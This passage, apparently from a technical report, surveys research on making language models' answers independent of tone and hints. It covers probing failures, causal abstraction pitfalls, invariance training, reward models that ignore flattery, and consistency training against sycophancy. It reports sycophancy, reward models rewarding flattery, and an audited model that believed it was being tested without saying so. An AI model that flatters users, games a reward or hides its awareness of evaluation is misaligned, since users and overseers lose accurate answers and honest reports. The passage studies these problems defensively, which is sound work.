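Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. The table compares a probe for the correct answer with a probe for an angry tone. Each cell gives $p^+$ and $p^-$:

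| Prompt | Probe for the correct answer | Probe for anger |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? (calm) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Are cats mammals? (angry) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is the Moon a planet? (calm) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is the Moon a planet? (angry) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The loss is zero in all eight cases. The probe for anger satisfies the negation rule perfectly, although it has nothing to do with cats or the Moon.

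Suppose we also require the probe to give the same output for the calm and angry versions of a question. That eliminates the probe for anger, but a probe that outputs 1, 0 for every question about animals still passes. If both versions quote the same expert, a probe for the expert's opinion also passes. This requirement rules out features of tone, but not the many other features that stay the same when the tone changes.

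The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that a simple linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data find in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

On ordinary prompts, the methods separated positive from negative reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The standard methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes.

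In a more realistic version, each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers note that a probe could get the same result by checking whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, so the probes may not represent her opinion itself. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the information that the unsupervised methods missed.

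CCS could also pick up an opinion that Alice had not stated. In another test, worked examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, where she was always wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer for new texts about companies. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct answer.

These methods tend to find the most prominent feature in the activations. The normalization in the second step of CCS removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out, the next most prominent need not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem. A capable model probably represents what other people believe, and an expert's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge.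 Consistency alone may therefore not separate the two, which is the distinction that matters for sycophancy.

### When the map does the computing

Interchange interventions seem to avoid this problem because they test what activations do. But their result depends on how freely researchers can search for the variable. DAS allows only linear maps between activations and variables, although the definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without the linear restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof mainly assumes that the network solves the task, that every layer retains all the information in the prompt, and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that leads to it.

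The swap between 2 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 1 + 5 in the previous section should produce 11 if the network starts by adding the first two numbers. But if the activations retain both prompts in full, a sufficiently flexible map can compute 6 + 1 + 4 from them and produce a state that makes the network output 11. The map has then done the addition, and the network may work in some other way.

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice, even for networks that fail at the task. In a small network with random weights, a non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal. They also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the IIA for the model with 410 million parameters was nearly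 perfect before training began and throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task at around step 3,000. Flexible maps don't fit every algorithm in practice, however. In the small network, one other algorithm stayed at about 50% under every map, probably because the non-linear map was too small.

Restricting the maps to linear ones makes a high score more informative. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained Pythia model, so the score was evidence about what the model had learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also notes that nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. This is only weak support for the restriction, because most researchers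 have searched with linear maps and would have missed variables represented non-linearly.

Testing a map on unfamiliar framings is a second safeguard. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on examples they had not used to learn the map, so the map generalized to new examples of the same kind. But their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs, and a different framing is a harder test. In Wu and colleagues' study of the price question, linear maps scored well even in a network with random weights, but only the trained model's score held up when the prompt changed. A fairly high score may mean little by itself, so researchers also need a random network for comparison.

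### Dormant pathways

A linear map can still mislead if the swap activates a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". In an example with two units, the first unit is 1 when the answer is (A) and −1 when it is (B), but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second unit, and would choose (A) if it were 1, but it is always 0 on ordinary prompts. The model works out its answer somewhere else.

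Suppose the search returns the direction halfway between the two units, (0.71, 0.71). The base prompt has the answer (B) and the state (−1, 0), and the source prompt has the answer (A) and the state (1, 0). Their difference along this direction is about 1.41, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base state:

$$(-1,\ 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) \approx (0,\ 1)$$

The second unit is now 1, and the model changes its answer to (A), as it would if the direction carried the answer. But copying both units in full from the source gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged because later layers ignore the first unit. The effect depends on a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

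Testing the direction on angry prompts would not reveal the mistake. If the first unit tracks the answer under both tones, the swap will work equally well in both, and the researchers may conclude they have found an invariant mechanism. A better check is to copy the whole state as well, and to see whether the part of the direction that later layers read varies between ordinary prompts, which it never does in the example.

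Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. Wu and colleagues replied that the proposed test for illusions would also reject some explanations that seem correct. A useful direction can include a component that has no effect on later layers, so such a component doesn't by itself make the result an illusion.

### Is a partial tool good enough?

Some researchers think interpretability can be useful without meeting such strict standards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks and now aims to solve specific safety problems, measuring its progress with experiments.

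Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on fully understanding neural networks' mechanisms by breaking them into interpretable components. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now favours research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, and can't wait for a complete account of how the models work.

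*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, a tool for inspecting activations. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. In principle, different descriptions could allow equally good reconstruction, much as different probes can have zero loss in CCS. The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, which was sensible because the descriptions could be wrong.

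Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that worked on one distribution of text and failed on another. Their objection is strongest when nobody can test the tool in the setting where it matters. An auditor can follow up a suspicious description with other tests, but a developer who relies on a direction to keep answers stable under every future tone has no such check for tones nobody has tried.

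How precisely researchers must identify a variable also depends on what they want to do with it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that classifying cases into two groups works even if the recovered directions are mixtures, as long as a linear boundary still separates the groups. A monitor that flags angry prompts could therefore use such directions. Steering may require only the subspace for a group of related concepts. To reduce the influence of tone without changing the answer, researchers would have to separate the tone subspace from the answer subspace, but they wouldn't need separate directions for anger, disgust and joy. Editing a particular piece of knowledge is more demanding because researchers must isolate that piece.

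## Can training across environments make reasoning less dependent on context?

Researchers must isolate a computation before they can edit it. Training across environments avoids this step, but it needs data divided into suitable environments, and most collections of text have no labels showing how to divide them.

### Where environments come from

The easiest way to divide text is by source. Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) note in *Invariant Language Modeling* that text already comes from distinct settings, such as encyclopedias, news and social media. However, sources differ in subject, vocabulary and difficulty all at once, so a developer has little control over which features will look unstable. Dividing by source may also miss the feature that matters. For example, if users' hints are about as reliable on forums as in emails, they will look stable across those sources.

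Rewriting one problem in several ways gives more control. The emotional versions of each question in *TEMPER* could serve as environments, since they are meant to have the same correct answer. But rewriting costs money, introduces errors, and covers only the cues people think of.

Developers can also search for environments automatically. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, divide a data set according to the mistakes that classifiers make on it. One of their examples is a set of bird photographs in which 95% of the birds appear against their usual background, such as waterbirds on water. A classifier that relies on the background gets the other 5% wrong, so its errors show where the shortcut fails. The difficulty is that a large network soon memorizes these exceptions. XRM (cross-risk minimization) counters this in four steps:

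1. Split the training data at random into two halves, and train one classifier on each half.
2. During training, have each classifier predict the labels of the half it is not learning from. If a prediction is confident but wrong, replace the example's label with the predicted one, with a probability that rises with the confidence.
3. Try several training settings, and keep the pair of classifiers with the most replaced labels at the end.
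4. Put every example that either classifier gets wrong, judged by its original label, into one environment and the rest into another.

With $K$ classes and a confidence of $p$, the probability of replacing a label in the second step is

$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\frac{K}{K-1}$$

For two classes, this is 0 when the classifier is guessing ($p = 0.5$) and 0.8 when $p = 0.9$. The replacements are meant to make the classifiers worse. Once a landbird photographed on water is labeled "waterbird", training on it also pushes the classifier to rely on the background.

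A separate algorithm then trains the final model on these environments. Pezeshki and colleagues used GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss, where a group is a combination of label and environment. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images was 88.1%, compared with 86.5% with environments labelled by people and 66.4% with ordinary training. XRM can also reveal cues that nobody has named. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs without environment labels, it separated planes in blue skies from less typical pictures of planes.

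The gain was smaller on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.8%.

XRM relies on the feature to ignore being easier to learn than the one to keep. Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with two versions of the coloured digits that look identical once the training environments are pooled, so the pooled data can't show which feature is stable. When shape was the stable feature, XRM with GroupDRO scored 71% in the test and ERM scored 37%, but when colour was stable, XRM scored 57% and ERM scored 85%.

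The assumption is often reasonable for prompts, because following a hint is easier than solving a hard problem. It can fail when the questions are easy, the hints are subtle and some of the labels are wrong. The classifiers would then learn the content first, and their mistakes would be on the prompts where the content disagrees with the label. The content would look unreliable across the two environments and the hint equally reliable in both, so an invariance method would keep the hint.

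### Output heads that take turns

Peyrard and colleagues applied IRM to language models in 2021, using two small models that predict missing words, distilBERT and RoBERTa. Their method replaces the IRM penalty with a training schedule. The model has one shared body $\phi$ and a separate *head* $w_e$ for each of $n$ environments. A head is the final part of the network, which turns activations into a score for every word. The model always averages the scores of all the heads:

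$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e(\phi(x))\Big)$$

Training alternates between the environments. When it is environment 2's turn, the model receives a batch of text from that environment, and training updates only the body and head 2. Each head therefore pulls the shared prediction towards its own environment. Earlier theoretical work had shown that the features solve the IRM problem once the heads reach an equilibrium. Peyrard and colleagues changed the schedule slightly by updating the body on every turn, because this made training more stable.

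They tested the method in settings where they knew which feature the model should ignore. In one, the first environment contained plain Wikipedia articles and the second contained whole web pages, including HTML. They measured perplexity on plain articles. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the missing words higher probabilities. DistilBERT's perplexity was 14.43 before the extra training, 4.71 after ordinary training on both environments and 4.43 after training with heads that took turns. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from training on the new data.

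Taking turns between environments showed a clearer benefit in another experiment, in which researchers swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in part of a text collection. With equal amounts of swapped and original text, taking turns and ordinary training both greatly reduced the models' preference for one gender. With a tenth as much swapped text as original, taking turns still worked about as well as ordinary training had with equal amounts, but ordinary training did much worse. This matters for framing because misleading hints are probably rare in ordinary text. However, taking turns also gives a small environment as many updates as a large one, so repeating the scarce text might have had a similar effect.

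The researchers also trained the models on 11 sources from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and tested them on the other nine. On those nine, distilBERT's perplexity was 31.52 with ordinary training and 30.32 with the new method.

Some of these gains come from having several heads. For comparison, Peyrard and colleagues averaged the same number of heads but updated all of them on every batch. Across all the experiments, they estimated that this version would beat ordinary training 72% of the time under matched settings. They also estimated that updating the heads in turn would beat updating them all together 63% of the time.

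### Masking gradients that disagree

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, use rewritten problems as environments and apply invariance to each weight in the network. They had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of 50,000 problems, as a graph of which statements depend on which, and then write one new problem with the same structure in each of mathematics, medicine, law and science. A problem about dollars might become one about doses of a drug. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remained, each with step-by-step solutions.

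The researchers used these solutions to train a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, through a low-rank adapter. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each subject separately, calculate the gradient of the loss for each weight.
2. For each weight, calculate the average gradient $\bar g$ and the variance $V$ across the four subjects.
3. Multiply the average by a mask that shrinks as the variance grows, $\bar g \cdot e^{-\tau V}$, with $\tau = 0.5$.
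4. Replace the resulting matrix with its closest approximation of rank 16, and split this into two thin matrices that update the two parts of the adapter.

Here is the mask applied to two weights with made-up gradients:

| | Maths | Medicine | Law | Science | Average | Variance | Mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

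The mask leaves weight 1 almost untouched and reduces the gradient for weight 2 by 71%, whereas averaging alone would treat the two weights alike. Cheng and colleagues reason that when the subjects agree about a weight, that weight probably serves the logic they share, and that disagreement indicates a shortcut. But subjects can also disagree for legitimate reasons, because a medical solution needs different words from a legal one.

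Across four reasoning benchmarks, accuracy on problems unlike the training data averaged 77.0% with this method and 63.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. A measure of how much the activations varied between the four versions of a problem also fell, from 0.142 to 0.031. This suggests that the model represents the four versions more similarly, although the measure would also fall if all the activations became smaller.

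Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. On three of the benchmarks, accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points without the mask and by 12.6 points with data from only one subject. By this comparison, using varied data without the mask added about 8.4 points, twice as much as the mask did.

Another result contradicts this. The ordinary fine-tuning baseline also used the problems from all four subjects, but it scored about 9 points lower than the version without the mask. As described, the two were trained in almost the same way, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain the gap. The baseline was only 1.2 points better than fine-tuning on the original problems without the rewritten versions. If that comparison is right, nearly all of the method's improvement came from something other than varied data.

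The update rule also raises doubts because its mask depends on the size of the gradients. If the gradients in the table were a thousand times smaller, the variances would be a million times smaller and both masks would round to 1. Gradients for single weights in a model of this size are usually far below 1, and the published algorithm does not rescale them before computing the mask.

The last step may move a weight the wrong way. Suppose the two thin matrices are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, so the adapter's weight is $ab$. If the masked gradient is 4, training should reduce $ab$. The published rule can split the 4 into 2 and 2 and subtract a small multiple of 2 from each number. This reduces $ab$ if $a$ and $b$ are positive but increases it if they are negative. The reported gains may therefore have a different cause from the one the paper gives.

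The study is only indirect evidence about how a current model would handle an angry prompt, because it used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and its environments differed in subject rather than tone. The method might work better with environments that differ in tone. Calm and angry versions of a problem can share the same solution word for word, so the wording of the solution would not make the gradients disagree.

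In one test, accuracy rose by about 10 points when versions of the same problem appeared in both the training set and the test set. Researchers should therefore keep all versions of a problem in the same set.

### Replacing words and shuffling statements

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) removes irrelevant content from the problem instead of changing the update rule. GPT-4o-mini replaces the events in each problem with random capital letters, so "husbands set the alarm" might become "C = 1". Gui and Ji fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rewritten problems and rewrite every test question the same way.

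When the letters were always assigned in alphabetical order instead of at random, the model learned faster at first but ended with lower accuracy. Gui and Ji attribute this to new spurious correlations that formed during fine-tuning.

They used two sets of questions with yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. PrOntoQA tests chains of facts such as "every cat is a feline", and CLadder tests reasoning about cause and effect. Each has a version that fits common sense and a version with events swapped or altered to make unlikely combinations. These are the accuracies with written reasoning, in per cent:

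| Test and training data | Ordinary, common sense | Ordinary, unlikely | Letters, common sense | Letters, unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples | 99.5 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 82.5 |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | 100.0 | 74.0 | 99.5 | 93.0 |
| CLadder, 100 examples | 68.0 | 68.9 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | 95.4 | 95.7 | 93.1 | 94.6 |

On PrOntoQA, ordinary fine-tuning left a 26-point gap between the two versions even with most of the data. Adding more examples that fit common sense did little to stop the model from relying on it. Replacing the events with letters reduced the gap to 6.5 points. CLadder had no such gap, and the letters helped there only when training examples were scarce.

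This method suits problems where the particular events don't matter. Gui and Ji acknowledge that it may remove useful context from other tasks. The replacement step would also need new instructions to remove an angry tone, because a tone is not an event.

*Selective Enforcement of Order-Invariant Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, addresses only changes in the order of causal statements. A model should draw the same conclusions from "A causes B" and "B causes C" in either order. The paper's training procedure penalizes preferences that depend on the order and reinforces reasoning that does not. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3, a small open model, from 59% to 98% on a test designed to isolate this failure, without harming performance on a set of other tests.

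The training targeted that failure, so a high score there is unsurprising. A more informative result is that Phi-3 improved significantly on the counterfactual questions in CLadder without training on them, and did not get worse on the easier kinds.

In *Order Doesn’t Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues pursue the same property by varying the data. They randomly shuffle the independent premises of logic problems and map which steps of a solution depend on which. Order suits either approach because a program can produce every valid reordering without changing the problem, but no program can do the same for tone.

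### Reward models that ignore flattery

A language model can also pick up a cue when developers train it to be an assistant. People compare pairs of replies, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer long or flattering replies, the assistant learns to write them.

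Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an invariance penalty to the reward model's training. They sort replies into bins by the attribute to ignore, such as length, and minimize

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

averaging the first term over all pairs of replies. Here $r_w$ is the score of the preferred reply and $r_l$ that of the rejected one, while $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. This term is ordinary training. $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty therefore pushes the reward model to give long and short replies the same range of scores. This is the condition $f(X) \perp Z$ from Veitch and colleagues.

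To test whether the penalty reduces flattery, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of preferred replies and 20% of rejected replies. They trained a Llama-3 8B model with each reward model and sampled 50 replies to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%. A conditional version, which compares scores separately within the preferred and rejected replies, reduced it to 19.8%.

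The conditional version probably worked better because most replies with the phrase were correct, so the plain penalty would punish even a reward model that judged only correctness. But the conditional version did badly when Wang and colleagues tried to remove a different cue from film reviews. Its accuracy on reviews with the cue averaged about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the plain penalty.

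The flattery experiment is also limited because the user's suggested answer is always correct in its prompts, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The results show that a penalty can stop a reward model from favouring a phrase, but not that it would stop the assistant from agreeing with wrong answers.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that such penalties work only for attributes someone has named in advance. Their reward model splits its representation of a reply into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part, from which training removes anything that predicts people's preferences. They report that this makes the model less sensitive to length and flattery.

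It is unclear why the split should put flattery in the non-causal part. If flattery predicts preferences throughout the data, the training objective rewards keeping it in the causal part and removing it from the non-causal one. The method also limits how much information the causal part can hold. This limit may exclude weak cues, but a strong cue would still be worth keeping.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on added data. A language model identifies the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. These rewrites teach the reward model which qualities should affect the score. To teach it to ignore irrelevant features, the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question,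 so a difference in score would have to come from something like length or style. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

### How much does the objective add to varied data?

Training on varied data can act as an invariance objective. For example, labeling two answers as a tie penalizes a reward model for scoring them differently. Training on calm and angry versions of a problem with the same correct answer similarly rewards a model for giving that answer to both. A separate invariance penalty can help only by reducing whatever dependence on tone remains after this training.

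When researchers have compared methods on the same data, the extra benefit has usually been small, as it was in DomainBed. Cheng and colleagues also tested IRM and V-REx on their problems in four subjects. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems averaged 63.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 66.7% with IRM, and 67.3% with V-REx. These gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are uncertain because the baseline is unexplained.

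A special objective may also get credit for gains that come simply from paying more attention to rare cases. Pezeshki and colleagues compared GroupDRO with reweighting, which is ordinary training that gives small groups more weight. Across seven data sets, using the environments found by XRM raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 78.1% with GroupDRO and from 60.9% to 75.4% with reweighting. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing the groups.

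The same would apply to misleading hints. In the earlier example, ERM followed hints when only 5% of the training prompts were misleading. A developer who can identify those prompts could sample ordinary and misleading ones equally often. Hints were right in 85% of the ordinary prompts and 10% of the misleading ones, so they would be right in only 47.5% of the balanced sample, while the content would be right in 75%. ERM would then follow the content without an invariance penalty.

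An invariance objective is more useful when nobody can write good pairs. For example, Wang and colleagues say it is very hard to take a reply of length 100 and construct the reply that would have resulted at length 50. A penalty on the distribution of scores doesn't need that second reply. But people and language models can rewrite a question in another tone fairly reliably, so varied data is the better first choice for tone.

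None of these studies measured how much a penalty reduces a model's dependence on tone. A direct test would be to fine-tune a current model on calm and emotional versions of the same questions, with and without the penalty, and then evaluate both resulting models on tones and rewriting tools that were absent from training. The test should also include questions on which the added remark is good evidence, to check whether the models have learned to ignore remarks they should use.

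## Does training a model to match its own neutral answers work?

*Consistency training* uses the model's own reply to the clean prompt as the target for the wrapped one. Unlike most methods that train across environments, it doesn't need a correct answer for every question. If a model answers 4 to "What is 2 + 2?", training teaches it to answer 4 even when the prompt adds that a math expert favours 5. This reduces sycophancy considerably in most tests. But the trained models also stop using correct hints, and the training can strengthen faults already in the clean replies.

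### Copying the clean reply

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version that works on the model's output, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT):

1. Ask the model a clean question and store its reply, including any written reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark in favour of one option.
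3. Fine-tune the model to produce the stored reply when it reads the wrapped prompt.

If $x'$ is the wrapped prompt and $y$ the stored reply, training minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x')$, the usual loss for imitating a text.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions so that the model would keep following instructions. The only cue was a user's suggested answer, which appeared in 64 wordings and at varying places in the prompt. They picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggests.

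Their measure is how much more often a cue makes the model choose a particular wrong option. If it picks (B) in 10% of replies to the clean prompt and 33% when the user suggests (B), the effect is 23 points. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on clean prompts with its own clean replies. These are some of the effects on question sets that were not in the training data, in percentage points:

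| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two replies to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

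BCT cut the effect of the trained cue by 86%, compared with 28% for the control. For untrained cues, the reductions averaged 37% with BCT and 12% with the control. BCT can't train directly on the order of two replies, because the replies must come in some order and so no prompt is free of that cue.

The improvement did not extend to rewording. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, and the researchers measured the entropy of the model's answers across paraphrases of the same question. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The original model scored 1.01 bits, and both the BCT model and the control scored 1.10, which means their answers varied slightly more. Emotional rewrites like those in *TEMPER* are also rewordings, so a developer who wants protection against tone would probably have to train on emotional rewrites. The main experiments on consistency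 training have used inserted hints instead.

Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control scored 61.1%, so the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general. Accuracy fell further, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, because the model had learned to ignore some remarks it needed.

### Copying the clean activations

Irpan and colleagues asked whether training could act on a model's internal state instead. They first used activation patching to check whether matching activations would help. On MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when they replaced its activations at every layer and position of the prompt with those from the clean prompt. Patching layer 20 alone raised it only to 65%, presumably because other layers could still carry the hint.

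The 86% is best read as an upper limit, because overwriting everything is almost the same as letting the model read the clean prompt. Even then, a model can pick the suggested option through an ordinary mistake.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) changes the weights so that the model reaches the clean state by itself. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\|\,h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

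where $x$ is the clean prompt and $h$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. The original weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed, so only the wrapped run moves. The average covers all layers but only the *shared suffix*, the longest run of tokens with which both prompts end. In the running example, the expert's remark comes first, so the suffix is the whole question with its options. Irpan and colleagues adopted this restriction because training on every position was unstable.

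The restriction limits what ACT can do about framing. If the hint comes last, the suffix is only the few fixed tokens that end every prompt. An angry rewrite also leaves little to match because it changes the question's wording.

Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided a wrong suggestion, with its accuracy on clean MMLU questions in brackets:

| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
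|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

The Gemma models gained 10 to 15 points, usually without losing accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less sycophantic to begin with and gained little. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT only did as well as patching a single layer, so the trained model was still far from the clean state that full patching imposes.

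Using the model's own replies matters. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. A related method, which also trains the model away from its current reply to the wrapped prompt, did better than the other methods on the smallest model (72.0%) but worse than them on Flash (73.0%). Both BCT and ACT made models less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests. BCT had the larger effect, but it also made models refuse more harmless requests.

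### Matching MLP states or attention patterns

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two more targets. The first is the activations inside each MLP block, which training pulls towards the direction they have on the clean prompt. The second is the attention pattern, meaning how each head divides its attention among the tokens. Matching it should stop a hint from drawing attention away from the question. Its loss is

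$$\frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{\ell,\,h,\,t} \mathrm{JSD}\big(A^{(\ell,h)}_{t}(x)\,\big\|\,A^{(\ell,h)}_{t}(x')\big)$$

averaged over $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $n$ shared positions. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two patterns $A$ agree. Both versions train only low-rank adapters on the attention heads, so the MLP blocks keep their original weights.

Gautam and colleagues compared the four targets on five open models. In the two middle columns, 100 means that the hints were as effective as before training. The last column is the percentage of answers that agreed with the user on a benchmark from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy:

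| What training matches | Held-out test | Hints on MMLU | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Output (BCT) | 78 | 95 | 78 |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| MLP states | 19 | 10 | 84 |
| Attention patterns | 1.9 | 8.5 | 84 |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of hints on multiple-choice questions, with little change in accuracy. But the models remained highly sycophantic on Anthropic's benchmark, so the training mostly taught them to resist one kind of prompt.

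BCT's poor results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found it about as good as ACT. Both studies tested Gemma 3 4B. In one, BCT raised the model's resistance by 12 points, while in the other, the effect of hints on MMLU was still 52 points after BCT. The two teams used different training set-ups, and the ranking of the methods seems to depend on such differences.

Gautam and colleagues measured the average shift that each method causes in Gemma 3 4B's activations on the same 300 prompts. The three internal methods shifted activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention outputs at layer 13 and 0.79 in the MLP outputs. The shift from BCT, which uses ordinary fine-tuning, was unrelated to this direction at layer 13 and partly opposed to it at layer 28. The internal methods therefore seem to learn much the same correction, whichever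 quantity they match, while BCT learns a different one.

The researchers also say that the residual stream carries the correction. They added each method's shift to the original model at an early point, then subtracted the change it had caused in the residual stream at a later layer. The effect on the answer disappeared for all four methods. That result was almost guaranteed, because subtracting the whole change restores the stream.

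Gautam and colleagues also patched in the other direction, from the ACT model into the original Gemma 3 4B. They chose prompts on which the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the ACT model gave the right one. Copying one activation at layer 26 produced the right answer on 78% of these prompts, which shows that by that layer the ACT model's state contains enough to correct the answer. The patch may simply have copied the finished answer, since it worked best at layers 22 to 32, roughly the last third of the network. The experiment doesn't show how the ACT model arrived at that state, and Gautam and colleagues say they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

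In principle, ACT comes closer than BCT to protecting a mechanism, because if its loss were exactly zero, the network would pass through the same states on the question's tokens with or without the hint. But the loss never reaches zero, and the average can be low despite a small change in the direction that determines the answer. A direct test of protection would swap the relevant variable between wrapped prompts, both before and after training.

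### Right hints lose their influence too

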